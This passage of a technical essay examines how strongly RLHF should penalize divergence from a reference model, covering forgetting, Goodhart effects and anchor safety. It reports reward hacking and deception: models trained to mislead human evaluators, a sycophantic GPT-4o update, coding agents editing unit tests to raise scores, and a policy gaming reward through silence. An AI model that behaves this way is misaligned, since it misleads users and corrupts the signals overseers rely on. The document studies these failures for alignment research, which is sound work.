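*Beyond RLHF* does tune β separately for each amount of data, but in a toy problem with ten tokens and simulated preferences. It argues that a regularizer should fade to zero as data accumulate, because otherwise the model can't learn fully from the data. Ordinary RLHF then either keeps the policy tied to the reference model or lets its distribution collapse, as described earlier. In the toy problem, RLHF's error levelled off above zero even with the best β at each sample size. Adding an entropy bonus let the error keep falling.

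However, *Beyond RLHF* measures error as the distance from an ideal distribution over responses and assumes that people's choices reveal that distribution. A developer who only wants a high average reward would not count the collapse as a failure. The experiment is better evidence that a KL penalty alone can't recover the ideal distribution than it is about how quickly β should fall.

Two data sets with the same M may need different penalties if their comparisons differ in content. *β-DPO* (2024) varied β with the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. Pairs whose responses were similar in quality carried more useful information and allowed a lower β.

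The predicted effect of M would be easy to miss in any of these experiments. A sweep that doubles β at each step is too coarse to detect a change by a factor of 1.22. Ignoring the change could also do little harm. If a developer went from 10,000 comparisons to a million but left K at 9.2 nats when the best value had risen to 13.8, the policy would lose about 3% of the available gain on the best-of-N curve. The policy would lose 18% if the gain followed the theoretical ceiling instead.

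## Does more feedback reduce the need to protect existing abilities?

The budgets in the previous section are based on measurements of one task at a time, such as summarizing Reddit posts. A policy can improve at the task that annotators judge while getting worse at arithmetic or translation, and neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward would reflect the loss. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses the term catastrophic forgetting for a network's abrupt loss of what it learned on one task when it learns another. This happens because training on the new task changes weights that the old one relies on.

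More comparisons would weaken the case for protecting old abilities only if they made forgetting rarer or less harmful.

### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI ran into the problem with InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. People strongly preferred the resulting policies to GPT-3, but the policies did worse on several public benchmarks. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

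| | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The RLHF policies already had a KL penalty, with β = 0.02 and a supervised fine-tuned model as the anchor. An anchor of that kind can't restore what supervised fine-tuning has already destroyed. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the supervised baseline only 15.8. (The baseline is a rough guide to the anchor, which had fewer passes through the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.)

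Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the pull on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, this time toward pretrained GPT-3, by raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better. Each reinforcement learning update also raised the probability of text drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every training episode. This recovered most of the lost performance, as the last column shows, and hardly changed how much labellers liked the responses.

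This is probably because the two methods act on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with its anchor only on responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' requests. Of those requests, 2.6% asked for an answer based on a supplied passage, and translation was too rare to have its own category. The other method uses pretraining text, which draws on a far wider range of abilities.

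The mix also had drawbacks. It lowered the largest policy's rate of true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 76% to 71%. When the prompt also told the model to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the rate fell from 94% to 61%. Even with the mix, doubling the length of training pushed the small model's reading-comprehension scores slightly below GPT-3's. The KL penalty did not protect reading comprehension, but it was evidently still useful alongside the mix, since human ratings were poor at β = 0 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

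### When the old task is the prior

Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, treats protection against forgetting as Bayesian updating. Let θ stand for the network's weights. If the old and new data are independent given the weights, then

log p(θ | all data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) + a constant

So the posterior from the old task serves as the prior for the new one. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it with a normal curve for each weight, centred on the value θ* that the weight had after the old task. Training then minimizes

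loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The Fisher information Fᵢ measures how much the network's outputs on the old task depend on weight i, and λ sets the importance of the old task. Weights that mattered a lot are hard to change, while the others can change freely.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, creating new tasks by scrambling the pixels in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task when it moved to the second. A penalty that held every weight equally preserved much of the first task but constrained the network too much to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network did well on both. On sets of ten Atari games, the method let one network learn several games in sequence, though it didn't perform as well as ten separate networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in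 a paper with the same title and again found much less forgetting, though learning was slightly slower.

This is a genuine prior over weights, so it washes out as new data arrive. Consider a network with a single weight. The old task has 10,000 examples, each with loss θ²/2, and the new task has M examples, each with loss (θ − 1)²/2. With λ = 1, the weight that minimizes the total is

θ = M / (M + 10,000)

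The damage to the old task grows as the prior's share of the total pull shrinks. At M = 10,000, θ is 0.5 and the loss on each old example is 0.125. At M = 990,000, the prior supplies only 1% of the total pull, θ is 0.99, and the loss on each old example is 0.49, almost as high as if the old task had never existed.

Bayes' rule correctly gives the weight that best fits the pooled data, in which new examples outnumber old ones by 99 to 1. But a developer usually cares about how often people will use each ability, which doesn't depend on how many labels were collected. If users split their time evenly between the two tasks, the best weight is 0.5 at every M. To keep the weight at 0.5 as M grows from 10,000 to 990,000, the developer has to raise λ from 1 to 99, which keeps the old task's share of the average loss constant.

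Elastic weight consolidation also differs from the RLHF penalty in the inputs on which it measures change. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, half the sum of Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new networks on the old task's inputs. The RLHF penalty measures divergence on the new task's prompts, which would be a poor substitute unless changes on those prompts predicted damage elsewhere.

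### Does distance on the new task predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that more feedback does reduce the need to protect existing abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can in simulation. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities including common sense, general knowledge and coding. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

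To look for the cause, the researchers used a much smaller model that they could train to completion hundreds of times. This three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label digits by parity, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. They then trained it on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across both training methods, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on the parity task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the same kind of quadratic fit explained 71%.

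These figures use the opposite direction of KL from the RLHF penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues average over the original model's responses, KL(p ‖ q), while the penalty averages over the policy's, KL(q ‖ p). The two can give very different values for the changes that matter here. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time, and training cuts that to 0.001% while leaving the other answers in proportion. KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.11 nats, but KL(p ‖ q) is 0.83. In the digit experiment, KL in the penalty's direction still predicted forgetting well, with an R² of 0.93.

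Reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model without being told to. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for an idealized family of policies, that training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the passing policy with the smallest KL(q ‖ p) from the starting point. When the family includes every possible policy, that is the original model restricted to its passing responses, at a divergence of

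K = log(1 / original pass rate)

or 0.7 nats if the model already passed half the time and 2.3 if it passed one time in ten. As with the error-free checker earlier, what matters is how good the model already was. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly.

Despite this strong correlation, a third factor could be driving both divergence and forgetting. The best evidence against that comes from an intervention in the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So for this small network, choosing labels that keep it closer to its original outputs reduces forgetting even without reinforcement learning. Nobody ran the equivalent test on the language models, and Shenfeld and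 colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on one task should disturb another.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast between training methods but a weaker link to KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested them on the other tasks along with mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a larger model on general knowledge raised its general knowledge score by 11 points and lowered its other scores by an average of 38 points. Reinforcement learning raised the general knowledge score by 15 points and left the others unchanged.

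They also measured KL(p ‖ q) on the new task. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation. Some individual results are hard to square with any simple law:

| Model | Training | Divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Imitation of its own correct answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B | Imitation of a larger model, instruction following | 47.8 | 6.2 points |
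| Llama 1B | Reinforcement learning, Countdown | 70.6 | none (0.6-point gain) |

Part of the scatter may come from large differences in response length between tasks, since divergence adds up over tokens. But a developer who saw only the divergence column would still have guessed the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues credit *on-policy* data, meaning responses the current policy has just written, with limiting forgetting. They compared training with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), and saw a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every setting except Llama models trained on instruction following. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the penalty protects abilities. But most of the penalized runs forgot almost nothing, so there was little for the penalty to prevent. The penalized runs forgot most in the same Llama setting that was the exception, where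 the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 3 points.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose existing abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Supervised fine-tuning usually gave worse results, though on one set of hard science questions the supervised Qwen model beat both Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning.

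Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model uses. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their simplified theory, a policy trained with a vanishingly small KL penalty keeps the original model's relative probabilities of the strategies that the training problems reward, and stops using the rest. If another task needs one of the strategies it stopped using, the policy loses the ability to do that task, even though it found a solution close to the original model on every training problem.

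### What a small divergence guarantees

There is a mathematical guarantee that a small enough divergence protects abilities. Yamamoto and Kawahara appeal to a guarantee of this kind when they argue that preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while leaving the knowledge itself mostly intact. The standard version follows from Pinsker's inequality. Give every response a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a translation is correct. Then

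change in average score ≤ √(K/2)

For scores that range over an interval of width B, the limit is B√(K/2). It holds for any network and for either direction of KL, measured in nats. It requires measuring K on the prompts that test the ability, with the same distribution of prompts before and after.

A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points, and 0.5 nats limits it to 50. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing there or at the budgets of 9 to 14 nats suggested by the logarithmic law in the previous section. A tighter inequality wouldn't always help, because accuracy can fall to zero within these budgets. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, a policy restricted to its wrong answers is only log(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats away.

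The requirement about prompts causes more trouble. Suppose a fraction f of the training prompts exercise some ability, and K is the average divergence over all training prompts. In the worst case, all the movement happens on that fraction, where the divergence is then K/f. So the guarantee becomes

change in average score ≤ √( K / (2f) )

K would have to stay below 0.0005 nats to limit the change to 10 points on an ability that appears in 2.6% of prompts, as passage-based questions do in the InstructGPT data. If the ability never appears, f is zero and no value of K protects it. This fits what happened when OpenAI raised β a hundredfold, though a worst-case bound can't prove that this was the reason.

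### What extra labels leave out

In an earlier example, the reward model was still wrong about two rare responses after 990,000 extra comparisons, because none of them involved those responses. Labels can miss whole abilities in the same way. If every comparison is between chat responses, adding more won't show whether the policy can still translate. A developer who raises K because M has grown puts translation at risk and can't tell from the new labels how large the risk is.

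More feedback can still affect how much forgetting is worth accepting. With normally distributed scores, a budget of K raises true quality by ρσ√(2K), as in the previous section, where σ is the spread of true quality and ρ is the reward model's correlation with it. Suppose that each nat also does harm h to other abilities. The net benefit is

ρσ√(2K) − hK

which is largest at

K = ρ²σ² / (2h²)

If extra comparisons raise ρ from 0.5 to 0.6, the best K and the total harm both rise by 44%. The developer accepts the extra harm because each nat now yields more improvement. Even with a perfect reward model, the best K would be only four times the original.

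This is the earlier case in which each nat does a fixed amount of harm, so with calibrated scores the best β stays at h, whatever M is. Lowering β would require evidence from tests of the other abilities that h is smaller than the developer thought.

Real harm need not grow in proportion to K. The Countdown result suggests that some movement does no harm, while the math-trained models show that a policy can lose abilities as its in-domain scores improve. This makes h harder to predict, so the developer has more reason to measure it than to infer it from the size of a data set.

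### Protecting abilities without an anchor

If the KL penalty on the training prompts is so poor at preventing forgetting, other methods could do this instead, which is a good argument for dropping the penalty.

The most natural way for more feedback to reduce this need is to cover more tasks, so M can matter indirectly. Customers' requests cover many tasks, so collecting ten times as many would raise the number of passage-based prompts from roughly 860 to 8,600, enough to reward the policy for keeping its ability to handle them. But broader feedback helps mainly with the tasks it adds. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data, Qwen's coding improved, with no general improvement elsewhere. A million comparisons from one narrow source would do less for existing abilities than a much smaller set spread across tasks.

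Replaying pretraining data has the most direct support, because OpenAI found that it worked better than a stronger penalty. It needs no labels and covers abilities that nobody thought to list. But it doubled training time at the ratio of old to new data that OpenAI chose, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model usually doesn't have the original pretraining data.

Experiments on recent small models give good evidence that on-policy training reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues got most of this benefit from supervised fine-tuning by having the model write new training examples at the start of each pass and keeping only the correct ones. Generating all the examples from the initial model worked much less well. In their simulation, the advantage depended on the starting policy. When the policy was a single bell curve that had to stretch or move to cover a new task, reinforcement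 learning forgot slightly more than imitation. When it already had one peak for old knowledge and another near the new task, reinforcement learning could shift the second peak and leave the first alone. This advantage shrank and forgetting returned as the new task moved further away.

InstructGPT's results suggest that on-policy data alone may not be enough to protect existing abilities. Its reinforcement learning was on-policy and included a KL penalty, yet it scored 14 points below the supervised baseline on SQuADv2. The newer experiments used checkable tasks on which a response either passes or fails. Once nearly every response passes, the policy can gain little more reward, whereas it can keep raising its score from a learned reward model. That difference may explain why the results differ, but the models, length of training and benchmark formats differed too. The results from verifiable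 rewards therefore don't show that a developer training on human preferences can safely set β to zero.

Another option is weight averaging, where the developer takes a weighted average of the new and old models' weights after training, choosing the mixture by testing both old and new abilities. This removes the penalty from training, but the averaging still pulls the model back toward where it started. The advantage of averaging is that the developer can set the strength of that pull from measured losses on the old abilities, without retraining.

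All of these replies make a larger K more defensible, but none follows from a larger M unless the extra labels cover more kinds of task.

### Drifting back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later fine-tuning can quickly undo alignment training, and that models return toward their pretrained behaviour more easily than they move away from it. This is close to the reverse of the worry discussed so far, that feedback will overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

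In one experiment, they saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones and vice versa. Imitating an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three data sets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In another experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the positive or safe examples performed better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse after training on the opposite examples. The decline slowed as the models neared their pretrained behaviour. It was also steeper at first in larger models, and in versions of one small model pretrained on more text.

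Ji and colleagues compare the effect to springs of different stiffness. In their theory, a small amount of new data worsens a model's fit to each earlier data set in inverse proportion to that data set's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates about a thousand times as fast. The theory assumes that the model learns from all the data jointly, but real training happens in stages. It also suggests that the fit to a larger alignment set should deteriorate more slowly relative to the fit to the pretraining data, which seems to conflict with the faster declines they observed in models trained on more good data.

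These experiments also do not show that pretrained *abilities* persist without protection. The models drifted back because researchers trained them on opposite examples, and a tendency to write negative reviews is different from an ability to translate. InstructGPT regressed even though its pretraining set was vastly larger than its feedback set.

The results do bear on which model training should pull toward. Once a developer has trained a model on a lot of feedback, the behaviour learned from that feedback is an existing ability that the next round of training could erase. A pull toward the latest aligned model would help preserve that behaviour, while a strong pull toward the original pretrained model would work against it.

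## Can the anchor guard against errors that more feedback does not remove?

The remaining defence of the penalty is that it limits the damage from mistakes in the reward model. More feedback corrects some of these mistakes but not others. For any response,

reward model's score = gold reward + sampling noise + systematic error

Sampling noise arises because the reward model is fitted to only M comparisons. It shrinks as M grows, but systematic error stays the same size. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not those answers are correct, a reward model fitted to a hundred times as many of their choices only learns that preference more precisely.

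Both kinds of error matter once a policy optimizes the score. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, selecting high-scoring responses also selects for errors that happen to raise their scores, so the responses turn out worse than their scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, the score relates to quality in ordinary responses, but that relationship breaks down in extreme ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a case from a traffic simulator. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

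Regressional Goodhart reduces the gain from moving away from the pretrained model but doesn't turn it into a loss. In the earlier ratings example, noisy scores meant the policy needed more nats of KL divergence for the same gain, but lowering β still increased gold reward.

### An example with unlimited labels

Systematic error can reverse the improvement. Let X measure how useful a response is and B how agreeable it is, and suppose that under the reference model both are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A little extra agreeableness does almost no harm, but a lot of it does:

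gold reward = X − ¼B²

raters' reward = X + B

The developer has unlimited labels, so the reward model matches the raters exactly. The reward model's scores correlate with gold reward at 0.67 among the reference model's responses, which would seem fairly good in a validation test.

Tilting moves the averages of X and B up by 1/β each. The divergence is K = 1/β², and

gain in gold reward = 1/β − 1/(4β²) = √K − K/4

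| β | K (nats) | Gain in raters' reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | −15 |

The best β is 0.5. At 0.25 the policy is no better than the reference model, and below that it is worse. The raters' reward keeps rising as β falls. The formula for the gain has the same shape as the over-optimization curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, although here the reward model has no sampling noise.

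Having fewer labels does not change the best β. If independent noise with variance v is added to the scores, tilting moves X and B as before, so the best β is still 0.5. The divergence at that β is 4 + 2v nats, because the policy also shifts toward responses whose scores the noise raised. As labels accumulate and v falls from 4 to 0, the best K falls from 12 nats to 4.

A budget that grows with the logarithm of M would do badly here. Aouad and colleagues derived theirs for labels that depend only on the gold reward, so their theory doesn't include systematic error in the labels. In this example, their upper limit on useful K is 9.2 nats at 10,000 comparisons, where the gain is 0.73, and 13.8 nats at a million, where it is 0.26. At about nine million comparisons, the limit reaches 16 nats and the gain falls to zero.

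### Do real raters make such errors?

The example depends on raters who reward something harmful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the programming task, people had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests.

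Training made people approve of the outputs more often but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last two columns below show how often people accepted the model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
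| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward used no learned model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. After training, wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote, and they were also harder to read. This result does not depend on M, because the reward copied, without noise, a testing habit that misses bugs. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

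*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the original paper's code and disputes its findings. In the reading task, the reward model never received the story, and the policy received only its opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of cases. The policy could do little except guess and sound convincing, and the reward model could not distinguish a convincing guess from a correct answer.

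They then reran the version based on chat preferences with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged dense code.

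The original team told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything. Even so, the reading results are weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it, though better evidence about what kind of feedback helps. A judge who can't see the story can't learn which answer is right from any number of labels. Showing the story to both the judge and the policy solved the problem without more labels.

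A clearer case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

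More feedback made the systematic error worse in this case because the new feedback came from a source that sometimes favours agreeable answers. Testing with a small group of users did not reveal the problem because those users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The account leaves out how strongly the training penalized divergence, so we can't tell from it whether a tighter anchor would have helped.

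Coding agents have also modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores, according to recent reports cited in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026).

### Rare responses with enormous scores

In the example with X and B, the right β protects the policy, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that sometimes no β does. Whether any β works depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

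Suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for t above 1. A policy copies the reference model 99% of the time, and the rest of the time it writes responses whose errors exceed 1,000. This raises the average error by about 15 but costs only 0.15 nats:

K = 0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15

If one in 100,000 of the policy's responses instead has an error above a million, the average error again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model drops to 0.0003 nats. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy could raise the average error by at most 0.55 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

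Repeating this with ever larger thresholds gives policies whose scores grow without limit while they barely diverge from the reference model. Nearly all their responses are ordinary, so their true quality is no higher than the reference model's. The reward-tilted policy doesn't exist in this case, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β. Neither raising β nor setting a small budget K can solve the problem.

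The result is the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the tilted policy's average quality then grows without bound as β falls to zero, provided true quality has no upper limit. Under these conditions, a developer could keep weakening the pull.

This theorem relies heavily on the error being independent of true quality. In the example with X and B, all the tails are light, but the error is largest on agreeable responses, which also have low gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case. True quality is normal with variance 1. The score is exact for responses whose true quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it has independent noise with variance 4. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but the very highest scores mostly belong to mediocre responses with large positive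 errors. As the developer demands higher and higher scores, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to zero.

Testing whether real reward models have heavy tails is difficult. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-2-7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched automatically for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

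This is reassuring about that one reward model, but a sample of 16,000 contains few responses rarer than one in 16,000, or 9.7 nats. Trained policies often move further than that from the pretrained model, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the space. The light tails they observed also don't explain why gold reward declined in earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors and true quality are not independent.

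A developer could avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce errors of its own. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### How much does a better proxy loosen the pull?

Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't require independence or light tails. It uses the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward among the reference model's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations, and C standing for the coverage coefficient from learning theory,

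true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)(C − 1) ) ]

When the bracket is positive, the policy is guaranteed to be better than the reference model. The formula suggests penalizing √(C − 1), the square root of a chi-squared divergence. For scores rescaled to a standard spread, the penalty's coefficient would be √(1 − r²), which is zero for a perfect proxy.

More labels therefore justify a weaker pull, but only while they raise the correlation r. In the example with X and B, noise with v = 4 gives a correlation of 0.38 and a penalty coefficient of 0.92. Unlimited labels from the same raters would raise the correlation only to 0.67 and lower the coefficient to 0.75, a reduction of about a fifth.

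The guarantee is also very conservative. For the tilted policies in the example, it covers improvement only up to 0.54 nats, whereas the actual gain peaks at 4 nats and stays positive up to 16. A correlation measured on the reference model's responses gives little information about responses that the model rarely writes, so a bound that holds for every possible error must allow for the worst errors on them.

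In practice, penalties worked much better than that bound suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small reward model and scored it with a larger, more robust one. The supervised fine-tuned reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and finding the best coefficient required the larger reward model's scores. Most of the benefit came from preventing the drop in score, since even the best penalty improved on the reference model by only 0.57.

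The choice of what to penalize can matter more than the strength of the penalty. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference. Penalizing divergence in the situations the policy reached, together with its actions there, produced a large improvement. The two measures of divergence are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response but differ for agents that act over many steps, so a small divergence in an agent's actions is weaker evidence of safety.

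### When the anchor only imitates a safe policy

Even a strong pull toward the reference model helps only if that model is a good one to stay close to. Pretrained models learn to predict what people write, so they resemble people imperfectly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to such a model also stays close to the people the model imitates.

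The anchor does not necessarily guard against such errors. Suppose the people a pretrained model learned from would never take a certain action in some new situation, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000 because the training data contains too little evidence to rule it out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the people. Pretraining can't prevent this, because it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things people do but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do.

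Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours those with short programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people well, and add an instruction to pursue maximum reward once some event E has happened.
2. Until E happens, the original program and the altered one make identical predictions, so no data can favour either.
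3. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. After E, a policy can therefore follow the altered program at a one-off cost of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

A 20-bit instruction would add about 14 nats to the policy's divergence from the pretrained model, no matter how long the policy then pursued reward. The result is alarming only if pursuing the maximum reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume.

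More examples of human behaviour help very little. They rule out events that have already occurred, but the policy can wait for a simple event that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data. The theorem is about examples of behaviour, not comparisons, but it undercuts the idea that a larger pretraining set makes a generous budget safe.

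One experiment tested part of the argument by training a policy to play a teacher in a chat, with the pretrained Mixtral model as the anchor. Mixtral also played the student, and the policy earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the policy could diverge from Mixtral by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a limit of 10 nats, it used most of the allowed divergence to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

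Nearly all of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once the teacher and student had both gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers answers students with repeated silence.

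The experiment is small, and silence is far less dangerous than the behaviour in the theorem. The experiment also doesn't test the part of the theory about whether the policies that earn the most reward are generally simple. It does show that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, because in longer conversations the same total budget meant less divergence per token, but empty replies were at least as frequent.

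Cohen and colleagues propose a different anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible model of human behaviour gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the anchor gives it 0, and a policy with a finite budget can't take it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the plausible models include the true model of the people, a policy within a given budget of this anchor is also within that budget of the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a simple ensemble as a substitute where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

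Reference models can also have more mundane faults. Chandna and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point answered "B" to 88.5% of the two-choice questions. If it answered "A" to the rest, a policy that chose each answer half the time would have a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from it, so the penalty would discourage correcting the fault.

### Could enough feedback specify a safe goal?

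Marklund and colleagues study a more extreme version of the problem, in which a highly capable agent picks whichever achievable outcome scores highest on a fixed proxy reward. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The upper baseline is the result of acting without any knowledge of the world or of what people want, as when a robot with random controls falls over and does little harm. The lower baseline is the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, as when a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

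Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / a

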